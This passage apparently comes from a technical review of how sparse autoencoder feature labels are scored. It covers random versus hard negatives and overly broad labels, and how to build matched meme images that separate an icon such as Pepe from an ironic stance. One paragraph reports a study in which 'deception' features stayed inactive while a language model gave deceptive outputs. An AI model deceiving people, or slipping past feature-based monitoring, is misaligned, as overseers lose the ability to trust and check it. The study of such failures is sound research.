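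A score of 0.975 would look excellent, because the median detection score for real features in Paulo and colleagues' main tests was about 0.75. With only twenty active images in the test, labels A and B would give different predictions for just one of them.

The labeler could instead use 50 hateful and 50 harmless frog images, all of which activate the feature. Label A is right on all 100, while label B is right on only 50, which is no better than guessing. The random negatives had hidden this difference because both labels rule out unrelated images, such as a photograph of a bridge. The label "picture" would also be right on all 100 frog images, so a test also needs images that don't activate the feature to rule out labels that are too broad.

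Random negatives can completely hide the opposite mistake, a label that is too broad. Suppose another feature is active only on hateful uses of the frog, but its label is "cartoon frog". Every active image fits the label and no random image does, so the label scores 1.0 whether the labeler samples images that activate the feature strongly or weakly. On 50 hateful frog images that activate the feature and 50 harmless frog images that don't, the label would be right only half the time.

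Sampling active examples more widely fixes only some of these problems. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that responded to "buffer" and similar words. A label based on the texts that activated it most strongly covered things that separate or protect, while a label based on the whole range of activations also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. On texts from the whole range, the narrow label had a detection score of 0.74 and the wider one 0.93. The narrow label would probably have scored much higher on the strongest texts alone. For a feature about food and leftovers, though, the wide sample led the explainer to write a vague label about prepositions and quantities, which scored 0.54, while the label based on the strongest texts scored 0.89.

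### Labels that are too broad

Random negatives are a weak test of a label because most features are rarely active. Paulo and colleagues point out that most of the features they studied are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random inactive texts are very diverse. These texts rarely contain the word a feature responds to, so they can't show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in a certain context. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives an example from simulation scoring. A feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score.

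*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares labels with regular expressions, which are exact search patterns for text, to estimate how common overly broad labels are in one set of features. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The paper recommends hard negatives, which are examples that don't activate a feature but closely resemble those that do.

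The choice of formula also matters. Imagine a collection of 100,000 images in which 100 show the cartoon frog and activate the feature. Sixty of the 100 are hateful. Another 900 images show other cartoon characters and leave the feature inactive. The F1 score combines recall, R, which is the share of active images that fit the label, with precision, P, which is the share of fitting images that are active:

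F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Label | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon frog | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hateful use of the frog | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Cartoon character | 0.995 | 0.18 |

Balanced accuracy gives "cartoon character" almost the same score as the correct label, because the 900 other characters make up less than 1% of the inactive images. A small test could easily miss the problem, since a random sample of 100 inactive images has about a 40% chance of containing no cartoon characters.

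Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 such formulas on vision and language models. They started from the correct concept for each neuron and a record of which inputs contained it. In one test they deleted half of those inputs from the record to imitate a label that is too narrow. In another they added an equal number of wrong inputs to imitate one that is too broad. A sound formula should give a lower score in both cases.

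Balanced accuracy fell for 98.7% of neurons when the concept was too narrow, but for only 53.7% when it was too broad. Recall never fell when the concept was too broad. This is a serious problem for the common practice of showing people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether a label fits them, because that measures only recall. Five formulas passed both the too-narrow and too-broad tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, IoU (a measure of overlap), and the area under the precision-recall curve.

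Even a good formula can fail to penalize an overly broad label if the inputs are sampled badly. With evenly sampled inputs, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons when the concept was too broad. It fell for only 60.3% when half of the inputs came from the 0.2% that activated the neuron most strongly and the rest were random. Simulation scores commonly use this kind of sample. In a theoretical version of the test, every formula except recall handled broad concepts well if the neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs, but few SAE features are active that often.

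Testing a label on new images generated from it instead favors labels that are too narrow. An image generator given label B would draw hateful frogs, which would all activate the frog feature, but the test would not show that harmless frogs activate it too. Ferrando and colleagues tested their labels with generated images, so their test could make this mistake.

### Features that stay inactive on similar text

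A detection score is a poor measure of how many suitable texts a feature fails to activate on, because random negatives rarely include any. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this for features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They gave 15 texts that activated a feature to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

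GPT-4.1-mini was not given the feature's label. In early trials, adding automatic labels had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

The main test began with 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, and used the 2,061 that were active often enough and still responded to shortened versions of their own examples. Of these, 1,347 had label scores of at least 0.9. Most of those 1,347 also had high sensitivity, but 82 (about 6%) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (about 2%) on a fifth or fewer.

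Poor imitations could explain the low numbers, so Tian and colleagues ran a blind check. Human annotators compared 62 of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that did activate it. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of other texts that did activate the feature.

Eight features with label scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that three of these zeros may be artifacts, because the new passages began with the words that should have activated the feature, with no earlier text for context. The missing context probably doesn't explain the whole result, because most passages with short openings did activate their features.

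Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging between 0.92 and 0.94 in those with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The study did not include image features, but a similar shortfall in them would matter to anyone who uses a feature to count memes. If a feature is active on only half of the frog images in a collection, the label "cartoon frog" could still have a perfect detection score, but a count based on the feature would be half of what it should be.

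DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *The Secret Agenda* that several features in a language model with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the model's deceptive outputs. They call their findings preliminary. Such a label could still score well, because a feature can respond reliably to text about deception and yet be inactive when the model deceives someone.

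### One label for many features

An accurate label may also fit many other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalyzed 722 features from two language models that experts had labeled by hand for an earlier study. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label left about as much uncertainty about which feature it was as a choice among seven equally likely features.

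These figures may not be typical of SAE features. The most common labels in the collection are about grammar, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", so many of the features are closely related. Some are also in different layers of the same model, where a repeated label may be reasonable. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap at least as much, but did not test any.

A detection score cannot reveal this overlap because it tests a label against one feature at a time. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature with others that are active on many of the same texts. For each similar feature, the test uses pairs of texts in which the first activates only the original feature and the second activates only the similar one. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer judges that the label fits the first text better. A label that fits both texts equally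 well would get about 0.5.

McCann has not yet run this test, but it would be useful for memes. Suppose one feature responds to a grinning Pepe and another to a sad Pepe, and both are labeled "Pepe the Frog". Each label could score 1.0 for detection, but testing them on pairs of grinning and sad Pepes would show that neither label specifies which Pepe its feature responds to.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined features with similar labels in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. It used existing SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels, and more than 150 of them mentioned coffee.

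Five of the coffee features were in the same layer. For each one, the researchers chose ten words or phrases that fit its label especially well, such as "WiFi" for "references to cafés and coffee culture". They then measured how strongly all five features responded to every item. If the labels distinguished the features, each feature should have responded more strongly than the others to its own ten items. After the researchers put the features on a common scale, only two of the five did.

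The feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" depended on phrasing. It was active after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. The label described what usually follows those phrases in ordinary text.

Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but behaved differently. One responded to the letters "coff", in "coffin" as well as in "coffee". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The case closely resembles that of a frog feature labeled "happiness".

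Random negatives would probably not reveal the mistake. If 98 of 100 active texts mention coffee, two mention coffins and no random text mentions either, the label "references to coffee" still has a balanced accuracy of 0.99.

Ronge and colleagues chose individual cases to warn against generalizing from the field's best examples, and they do not estimate how often labels fail. They found some labels that matched their features well, including one for regret and sadness. But a feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads.

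### Random features with good labels

A high score doesn't show that the network learned the feature either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports on SAEs for language models whose parameters were random, so the models had learned nothing. The label scores were often close to those for a trained model, possibly because a random network can preserve some of the structure of its input. If a certain word always produces a similar pattern of activity, an SAE can find a feature for that word, and an explainer can label it correctly.

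Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used real activity from models but made part of the SAE random. Their three baselines restrict either the features' directions or their pattern of activity. The baselines scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on sparse probing, which uses a small number of features to detect a known concept (0.69 compared with 0.72). In a test of editing the model's behavior, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

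Some random baselines do much worse. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, an untrained SAE had a median detection score of 0.54, only slightly above chance. Korznikov and colleagues restrict only part of the SAE, so training can probably adapt the rest to the random parts. Their baselines resemble real SAEs much more closely than an untrained SAE does, so their result is a stronger challenge to label scores.

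*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses photographs of birds and everyday scenes to compare SAEs trained on CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activity. The measures it introduces clearly separated the trained SAEs from both baselines, but an older measure, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Applying this approach to memes would require a collection that people have annotated for both icon and stance.

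A random direction in CLIP could also fit the label "cartoon frog" if it happened to point toward frog memes. But Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well in words.

### When a score is enough

These problems are less serious if people treat labels as hypotheses, as Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic recommended in 2024. Nobody can read the examples for a million features, so a score that takes little compute helps people decide which labels to examine. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to quickly separate bad labels from good ones, and detection and fuzzing to check more closely. Scores can also rank labels correctly when the score values are misleading, as with labels A and B for the frog feature.

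This defense is enough when mistakes do little harm and somebody will check the result. A researcher looking for frog features can search the labels, discard those that score close to chance, and read the examples for the fifty that remain. A few wrong labels will waste some reading time. Average scores over hundreds of features can also help choose an explainer, unless one explainer tends to write broader labels and scores higher because of it.

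A label's score is not enough to justify acting on the label without another check. A platform that removes every image that activates a "hateful frog" feature could delete thousands of harmless ones. Ranking also becomes unreliable when the candidate labels differ only in stance. Random negatives don't distinguish such labels, so the ranking depends on how the scorer judges the images that activate the feature. A scorer that misses a few badly drawn frogs could put the wrong label first.

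A labeler who needs more than a ranking can improve the test without inventing a new score:

1. Use images that the explainer did not see when it wrote the label.
2. Sample active images of all strengths, without duplicate templates.
3. Use several groups of inactive images, including random ones, close look-alikes and images that activate a similar feature. Report a score for each group, because an average would hide the difference between easy and hard negatives.
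4. Score some rival labels, including one that is deliberately too broad and one that is too narrow. If they do as well as the proposed label, the test cannot tell them apart.
5. Run the whole procedure on a few random directions as well.
6. If the label mentions an attitude, add a matched contrast set.

Suppose the label "cartoon frog" scores 1.0 against random images but only 0.70 against look-alikes. If the label fits every active image, it must also fit 60% of the look-alikes, so the feature is inactive on many cartoon frogs. The labeler should compare those frogs with the active ones before settling on a label, since the difference might be a grin, a drawing style or the words around the frog.

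## Building test images that separate the icon from the attitude

Look-alike images can show whether a feature responds to all cartoon frogs or only to some. Testing whether it also responds to irony requires images that differ in attitude and as little else as possible. Researchers who study sarcasm and hateful memes have built tests of this kind for years. Their classifiers have often reached the right answer by relying on simple cues, such as a hashtag or a laugh track, and a feature labeled "irony" could be responding to equally simple cues.

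### Small changes that reverse the answer

Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset contains 10,000 memes and is designed so that neither the picture nor the words alone should be enough to identify hate. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a meme that is mean but not hateful, which puts the words "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. The same words are a compliment over a picture of roses, and the same skunk picture with the words "skunks have a very particular smell" is a plain statement.

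Kiela and colleagues use the term "benign confounder" for an altered version of a hateful meme, with the smallest replacement of the image or text that makes it harmless. The name is a little confusing, because researchers add these test items on purpose to expose a shortcut.

A classifier that uses only the words gives the same answer for the skunk and the roses, so it gets one of them wrong. A classifier that uses only the picture gets one of the two skunk memes wrong for the same reason. Either one can get at most two of the three versions right.

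The team started from more than a million images that people had posted in public social media groups in the United States. Filtering out duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators rebuilt memes from this set using stock photographs that preserved the original meaning, and discarded a meme if they found no suitable photograph. Other annotators rated the results for hatefulness. For the hateful memes, annotators then looked for benign confounders, which are replacement images or captions that make a meme harmless. If no new text could make a meme harmless, the image was hateful by itself. The work averaged 27 minutes per finished meme.

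Half of the test memes are hateful, so guessing gets 50% right. Classifiers given only the image got about 53%, a text-only classifier got 62.8%, and the best classifier given both got 69.5%. Trained annotators got 84.7%. These classifiers date from 2020, so the gap between them and people is out of date, but the text-only result still matters for test design. Part of the text-only classifier's gain over guessing is legitimate, because a tenth of the test memes are hateful in their words or image alone, nearly always in their words.

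Another part may come from how annotators wrote the harmless text. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that most of the hateful memes became harmless when the new text described the image. A classifier could therefore learn that plain descriptions are harmless without understanding any meme. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) explains that Facebook later added confounders that one classifier, VisualBERT, had misclassified to a new version of the dataset. This removes the shortcuts that VisualBERT used, but not necessarily those that other models use.

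### Hashtags, emoji and canned laughter

An earlier collection of sarcastic tweets with images, MMSD, had more obvious clues to the correct label. *MMoE* (2023) reports that MMSD's makers labeled tweets as sarcastic only if they had tags such as #sarcasm. *MMSD2.0* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that RoBERTa, a text-only language model, classified 93.97% of the test tweets correctly, compared with 87.36% for the best earlier system that used both text and images.

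Hashtags and emoji probably explain much of this. Sarcastic tweets averaged more than one hashtag, while the others averaged fewer than one. About 81% of distinct emoji appeared in only one of the two groups. Qin and colleagues deleted both kinds of cue and had people recheck every tweet in the "not sarcastic" group. The recheck moved about 1,100 tweets, or 8% of that group, into the sarcastic one. On the corrected dataset, MMSD2.0, RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 79.66%.

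That is still well above the 57% that a classifier would get by always predicting "not sarcastic". An image-only classifier got 72.02%, slightly more than on the original dataset. A high score from one source alone doesn't prove that a dataset is flawed, though, because some sarcasm is obvious from the words. *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm* (2022), which introduced the MUStARD++ collection of sitcom clips, separates sarcasm that is evident in the text from sarcasm that only the voice or face reveals. Labelers could sort ironic memes the same way, since a feature that responds only to words can detect some of them without combining the words with the image.

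MUStARD++ had giveaways of its own. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion*, identified three and removed them to make a new version, MUStARD++R:

- Canned laughter often follows sarcastic lines and rarely follows others. The researchers cut each clip to run from the first word to the last. A speech model's accuracy was 78.33% on the original clips and 63.03% on the new ones.
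- Some characters are sarcastic much more often than others, so a character's name helps a classifier guess. Sheldon in *The Big Bang Theory* is one of them.
- The dataset lists the emotion that a speaker shows and the one underneath. They differ in 99% of the sarcastic clips and 5.3% of the others, so a classifier with these labels hardly needs the clip.

Cutting the clips may also have removed pauses or facial reactions that convey sarcasm, so laughter may not explain the whole drop. MUStARD++R is free of these three shortcuts, but it may contain others. The character names are the closest parallel to a meme feature. Pepe can predict irony on a forum just as Sheldon's name predicts sarcasm in a sitcom, and a feature that responds only to Pepe would then look like an irony detector.

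### One image with three captions

Even without these cues, a classifier that calls every clash between picture and words sarcastic could score well if each example is scored separately. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) exposes this by taking 1,000 images with sarcastic captions from MMSD2.0 and giving each image two more captions. The literal caption describes what is visible, and Google's Gemma 3 wrote it under instructions not to infer any intention or emotion. The mismatched caption comes from a different image that looks similar, and it clashes with the picture even though nobody intended the clash to mean anything.

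A photograph of a flooded kitchen might have a sarcastic caption ("love what they've done with the place"), a literal one ("water covers a kitchen floor"), or a mismatched one ("a man mops a school corridor").

The researchers asked four vision-language models whether each caption was sarcastic with respect to its image. The models had to answer yes or no. Paired accuracy is the share of images for which a model gets both the sarcastic and the mismatched caption right. The researchers also calculated a continuous score for each answer:

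s = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They used these scores to compute the AUROC, the probability that a random sarcastic pair has a higher s than a random mismatched one. Chance is 50%. The last row below comes from two people who judged 400 image-caption pairs.

| | Sarcastic captions right | Mismatched captions right | Literal captions right | Paired accuracy | AUROC, sarcastic against mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
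| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.7% | 98.0% | 94.4% | 7.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.9% | 99.3% | 84.8% | 13.4% | 90.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 62.5% | 85.9% | 43.1% | 50.6% | 85.5% |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.4% | 96.7% | 39.2% | 10.2% | 82.5% |
| People | 71.5% | 100.0% | 93.5% | 71.5% | |

Qwen's results are consistent because a model can rank two captions correctly and still answer no to both, as when a sarcastic caption scores −1 and a mismatched one scores −4. Qwen answered no to nearly everything, so its paired accuracy could not exceed the 13.9% of sarcastic captions it recognized. A labeler should therefore compare how strongly a feature responds to sincere and ironic images, not just check whether it is active. Yes-or-no scoring may similarly hide a difference that the scorer's probabilities would show.

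Qwen's 90.0% is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. The AUROC for sarcastic against literal captions was only 62.3% for Qwen, 51.7% for LLaVA and 14.2% for Idefics2, which ranked the literal captions as more sarcastic. Since only the mismatched captions don't belong with their image, these three models may partly have been scoring whether the caption was related to the picture. Mukhametsharip and colleagues describe LLaVA as treating any inconsistency as sarcasm, but it called 57% of the literal captions sarcastic and only 14% of the mismatched ones.

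Asking the models to reason step by step raised Qwen's paired accuracy to 38.3% but lowered LLaVA's to 28.1%, because LLaVA then labeled 70% of the mismatched captions sarcastic.

### Adding and removing cues

Mukhametsharip and colleagues also added words to the mismatched captions. They used verbal cues such as "lol", social media style cues such as hashtags or user mentions, and invented text that supposedly came from the image. LLaVA's accuracy on mismatched captions fell from 85.9% to 50.7% with the style cues, 40.4% with the verbal cues and 9.4% with the supposed image text. Qwen's fell from 99.3% to between 76.1% and 88.3%. The other two models' accuracy changed less, but they answered "no" so often that the additions had little chance to affect them.

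Adding a few words to a caption can clearly change LLaVA's answer, but it is less certain that each new answer is wrong. The researchers assume that a mismatched caption remains unsarcastic after the addition, but a person who reads one ending in "lol" might reasonably suspect a joke.

The opposite experiment, in which they removed cues from sarcastic captions, supports much less than they conclude from it. They interpret low accuracy after removal as a sign that InternVL and Idefics2 had relied on the cues. But InternVL had recognized only 7.7% of sarcastic captions to begin with, and it recognized between 4.3% and 6.7% after removal. Only 19 captions contained a verbal cue, so InternVL's 5.3% for that group is a single caption. LLaVA averaged 97.3% after removal, compared with 62.5% on all 1,000 sarcastic captions, but its accuracy should have fallen if it had relied on the cues. The captions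 with removable cues may also differ in kind from the rest, so comparing them with the full set is unreliable.

PragMatch has a more basic weakness. A BERT classifier that saw only the captions distinguished the three kinds with 99.6% accuracy. People wrote the sarcastic captions for social media and a model wrote the literal ones, so a classifier can tell them apart by style. LLaVA's paired accuracy rose from 50.6% to 71.6% without the images. The experiments with added cues are safer because they change one caption and keep everything else the same.

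The two annotators agreed on 77.5% of the main sarcasm judgments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.618. This is decent agreement, but it leaves some of the "correct" answers open to dispute.

### Results from newer models

The four models in PragMatch are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and date from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody appears to have published PragMatch results for a current frontier model, so the low paired accuracies don't establish a limit on what AI can do.

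Some newer models have sarcasm scores, though not from matched pairs. *Dynamic Gated Cross-Modal Fusion with Sarcastic-aware Contrastive Regularization for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 got 72.85% right on the MMSD2.0 test without any training examples. The paper's own much smaller system, trained on the dataset, got 89.66%. GPT-5.4 had no chance to learn what the dataset's annotators count as sarcastic, so the gap doesn't show that it understands sarcasm less well. *SarcasmMiner* (2026) reports 66.95% for Qwen3-Omni-30B on the sitcom clips of MUStARD++, also without training examples.

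Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closer with a test on speech in *When Models Hear What They Expect*. They took sincere lines from television that two Qwen models had classified correctly, then raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses without changing the words. Depending on the model and the kind of audio, the Qwen models then classified 19% to 41% of the Chinese lines and 34% to 61% of the English ones as sarcastic. The same edits changed 4.7% to 17.1% of the answers from Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

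Sarcastic lines in the English collection had a lower pitch than sincere ones, so the models were responding to a stereotype of expressive speech. Some human listeners might also hear sarcasm in the altered clips, which would make the errors less serious. Chen and colleagues' procedure is worth copying for features. They looked for what the false alarms had in common, then imposed that trait on different examples and counted how many answers changed.

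### Crossing the icon with the stance

PragMatch can't directly test a feature in an image encoder. The encoder doesn't receive the caption, so the feature has the same value for all three versions of an image. For such a feature, the stance has to change within the image, usually through the printed words or the scene. PragMatch's captions could work unchanged for a feature in a later part of a vision-language model that combines the image and the caption.

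For an image feature, the labeler can cross two factors, so that the icon is either present or absent and the stance is either sincere or ironic. But adding water to the kitchen to make a cheerful frog ironic creates a new confounder, since a feature for water would then seem to respond to irony. Using each scene and each phrase in both stances solves most of this:

| Printed words | Scene | Likely stance |
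|---|---|---|
| "feels good man" | New kitchen | Sincere |
| "feels good man" | Flooded kitchen | Ironic |
| "feels bad man" | Flooded kitchen | Sincere |
| "feels bad man" | New kitchen | Ironic, as a mock complaint |

The labeler makes each of these twice, once with a blank-faced Pepe and once with a different cartoon character, which gives a matched set of eight images.

Suppose a feature responds to the words and the scene separately, and the two responses add up. Let g and b be its responses to the good and bad phrases, and n and w its responses to the new kitchen and the water. Its average over the sincere images is

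½[(g + n) + (b + w)]

and its average over the ironic ones is

½[(g + w) + (b + n)]

These are equal, so a feature that only adds up familiar cues shows no effect of stance. A difference can arise only if the response depends on how the words and the scene combine. The cues' effects may not cancel after ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the labeler should also compare the values before that step. The labeler can also use the same images to test the label "happiness" by comparing all the images with cheerful words to all those with gloomy ones.

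In an invented example, a feature has these average values over many matched sets:

| | Sincere | Ironic |
|---|---|---|
| Pepe present | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Pepe absent | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The effect of the icon is the average with Pepe minus the average without him:

(8.0 + 7.6)/2 − (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 7.3

The effect of stance is the ironic average minus the sincere average:

(7.6 + 0.6)/2 − (8.0 + 0.4)/2 = −0.1

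The interaction measures whether irony has a different effect when the frog is there:

(7.6 − 8.0) − (0.6 − 0.4) = −0.6

The icon changes the feature by 7.3, far more than anything else does, so the label should name the icon. "Ironic frog" and "sincere frog" would both be wrong, even if all the original top images were ironic.

Other features would give quite different patterns. Here are three, also invented, with the four averages in the same order:

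| Averages (Pepe sincere, Pepe ironic, no Pepe sincere, no Pepe ironic) | Icon effect | Stance effect | Interaction | Reasonable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0, 7.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 7.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 | Pepe the Frog |
| 0.5, 7.5, 0.4, 7.3 | 0.15 | 6.95 | 0.1 | Irony, in these images |
| 0.6, 7.8, 0.3, 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 7.0 | Ironic uses of Pepe |

The feature in the bottom row responds only when an image combines a frog with irony. Without the interaction, the icon and stance effects might suggest that it responds a little to each on its own.

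Averages over a few images can mislead. If the difference between the ironic and sincere Pepe images varies from one matched set to the next with a standard deviation of 1.5, then 30 sets give the average difference a standard error of 1.5/√30, or about 0.27. The observed difference of −0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to 0.1, so the feature could respond slightly less to ironic frogs, or irony could make no difference. A difference of 7.3 would be clear with far fewer sets.

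A labeler can carry out the whole test as follows:

1. Write down the rival labels and the four averages that each one predicts, before measuring anything.
2. Make about 30 matched sets with different scenes and phrases. Thirty sets that all show kitchens would mostly test kitchens.
3. Ask people who know the meme to judge the stance of every image. They should not know the feature's values or the intended stance.
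4. Check whether the words or the scene alone can predict the stance, and repair the sets if they can.
5. Measure the feature on all the images, calculate the three effects within each set, and then average them.
6. Repeat the comparison with memes that people actually posted.

### Finding and editing the images

Images that a labeler edits are easy to match, but they may not resemble what people post. In *Demystifying Hateful Content*, Hee and Lee (2025) tested their classifier on both synthetic memes and memes collected online. The synthetic ones came from the Hateful Memes dataset. The others came from MAMI, a misogyny dataset drawn from social media and meme websites that shows how classifiers perform in a natural setting, and HarMeme, whose memes about COVID-19 come mainly from Google Images and public social media groups.

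Posted memes express real stances, but an ironic frog and a sincere frog from a forum will usually differ in many other ways. Edited images are therefore better for the main comparison, with posted ones as a check. If the stance effect is large in one collection and absent in the other, the feature probably responds to something that only one collection contains.

The Hateful Memes dataset is a poor source of images for testing icons because its memes were rebuilt on stock photographs, and a meme that depends on one particular frog would have been hard to rebuild that way. This may be one reason Hazman and colleagues found related memes for so few of its images.

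Editing can also introduce cues. If the labeler pastes a new character into every "Pepe absent" image and leaves the Pepe images untouched, a feature could respond to the traces of pasting. Every image should go through the same steps, so the Pepe images should have Pepe pasted back over himself. If the replacement character is brown and realistic, the icon effect will combine Pepe's identity with green color and cartoon outlines. Using several replacements, including a different green cartoon frog, helps separate these.

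Words are the most likely source of hidden style cues, since annotators and models both tend to repeat patterns when they write. In the Hateful Memes dataset the cue was plain description, and in PragMatch it was the difference between social media posts and model-written sentences. A simple classifier given only the printed words should be about 50% accurate at predicting stance in new sets. If it reaches 80%, the writer may have used exclamation marks mainly for irony, or made the ironic phrases longer. The labeler can also add a suspected cue, such as "lol" or a hashtag, to sincere images and see whether the feature's value changes. PragMatch ran the same experiment, which isolates the cue even if the rest of the set is imperfect.

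### When people disagree about the stance

The annotators in PragMatch missed 28.5% of the captions that the MMSD2.0 dataset labels sarcastic. They may have lacked context that the original followers had, or some of the labels may be wrong. We can't tell which from how the tweets were labeled, because MMSD2.0 uses two standards. Writers tagged most of the sarcastic tweets themselves, while later readers judged the other tweets not to be sarcastic. A tweet that the writer meant sarcastically, but that nobody tagged or recognized, would be labeled non-sarcastic, which is wrong by the writer's intent but right by the readers' judgment.

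Agreement also varies with the task. Qin and colleagues report a kappa of 0.811 when a new annotator relabeled 1,000 tweets, compared with PragMatch's 0.618 on material from the same dataset. Kiela and colleagues report 0.684 for hatefulness, with annotators who had four hours of training and a written definition. That definition includes exceptions that a viewer could not guess from the image, such as allowing attacks on terrorist groups.

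Different audiences can see entirely different attitudes in the same meme. A Pepe poster could look like sincere support to a protester in Hong Kong and like a far-right joke to an American who knows only the political versions. A test image like this may have no single correct attitude for the feature to match.

Communities may disagree about whether an image is ironic, so the labeler can record the share of raters in each community who consider it ironic. If nine out of ten regular users of a forum see irony in an image and three out of ten outsiders do, the image has two values, 0.9 and 0.3. The labeler can run the main test on images the groups agree about, then use the other images to check whether the feature follows one group's judgments. A feature that matches the judgments of the forum's users but not those of outsiders could still be labeled "irony", provided the labeler states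 in the label whose judgments it matches.

### Does a detector of irony work on other data?

Even a large stance effect in carefully matched frog images would show only that the feature detects the kinds of irony in those images. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison from language models. A rhetorical question, such as "who would ever agree with this?", is also non-literal, since the speaker doesn't want an answer, but it need not be ironic.

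The researchers used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, which annotators had marked as rhetorical or as real requests for information. They recorded the internal activity of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B on each one and looked for a direction that separated the two groups. Their simplest method subtracts one average from the other:

w = (average activity on rhetorical questions) − (average activity on real ones)

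A new question's score is the projection of its activity onto w. They also trained two ordinary linear classifiers, which give a direction in a similar way.

The Twitter and Reddit directions gave quite different lists of the most rhetorical questions, even though each separated the questions in the other dataset with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.2 to 0.4. The top 20% of questions under each direction often had a Jaccard index below 0.2. This index divides the number of questions in both lists by the number in either. If two lists of 20 questions out of 100 have seven in common, the index is 7/33, or 0.21. Two random lists would have about four in common and an index of 0.11, so the real lists overlapped only a little more than chance.

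On the Reddit data, the top-ranked examples for the direction from Reddit were long arguments in which a rhetorical question introduces the next point. The direction from Twitter ranked short, abrupt questions such as "Wait, what?" highest, and its second-highest example was a post that the annotators had marked as asking for information. A labeler who looked only at AUROC could have labeled both directions "rhetorical questions" and had little reason to doubt it.

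Some evidence suggests that training a model on one kind of non-literal language helps it with another. In *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025) trained a small language model on sarcastic Reddit comments before training it to detect hate speech, and its F1 score on one hate-speech dataset improved by 6%. The sarcasm may have helped, but so might the extra training on online comments.

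Yao and colleagues studied text and whole directions, not images or SAE features, so applying their result to memes is an inference. If rhetorical questions from two websites differ this much, irony in reaction images may well differ from irony in political memes. Before using "irony" as an unqualified label, a labeler should test the feature on a second set of images from another community, with other icons. Comparing the images that activate it most in each set would also help, because the feature can have similar overall accuracy on both sets while responding to a different kind of irony in each.

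### The closest test on sparse autoencoder features

No published study appears to have varied the icon and the stance independently to test SAE features that respond to memes. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the general case that people should be able to test explanations of vision models through controlled experiments. The closest experiment is in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), where Ma, Liang and colleagues tested whether "reasoning" features respond to reasoning or just to words such as "wait" and "therefore".

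Ma and colleagues compared text that contains step-by-step reasoning with text that does not, and selected the 100 features whose activity differed most. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words that activated it most strongly into text without any reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest response, which makes a high share more likely, but they required the change to be statistically significant.

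The researchers then used a language model to try to disprove the label "reasoning" for the features that had not responded. The model wrote texts that activated a feature but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased real reasoning so that the meaning stayed the same but the feature became inactive. No feature the researchers examined met all their criteria for representing reasoning.

They also offer a mathematical explanation, which would apply to memes if irony varies as much as reasoning does. It assumes that every feature's direction is at right angles to the others, and that an SAE's feature values minimize its usual training objective, the squared error plus λ times the total feature activity. Each feature's best value is then the size of the model's activity along its direction minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative.

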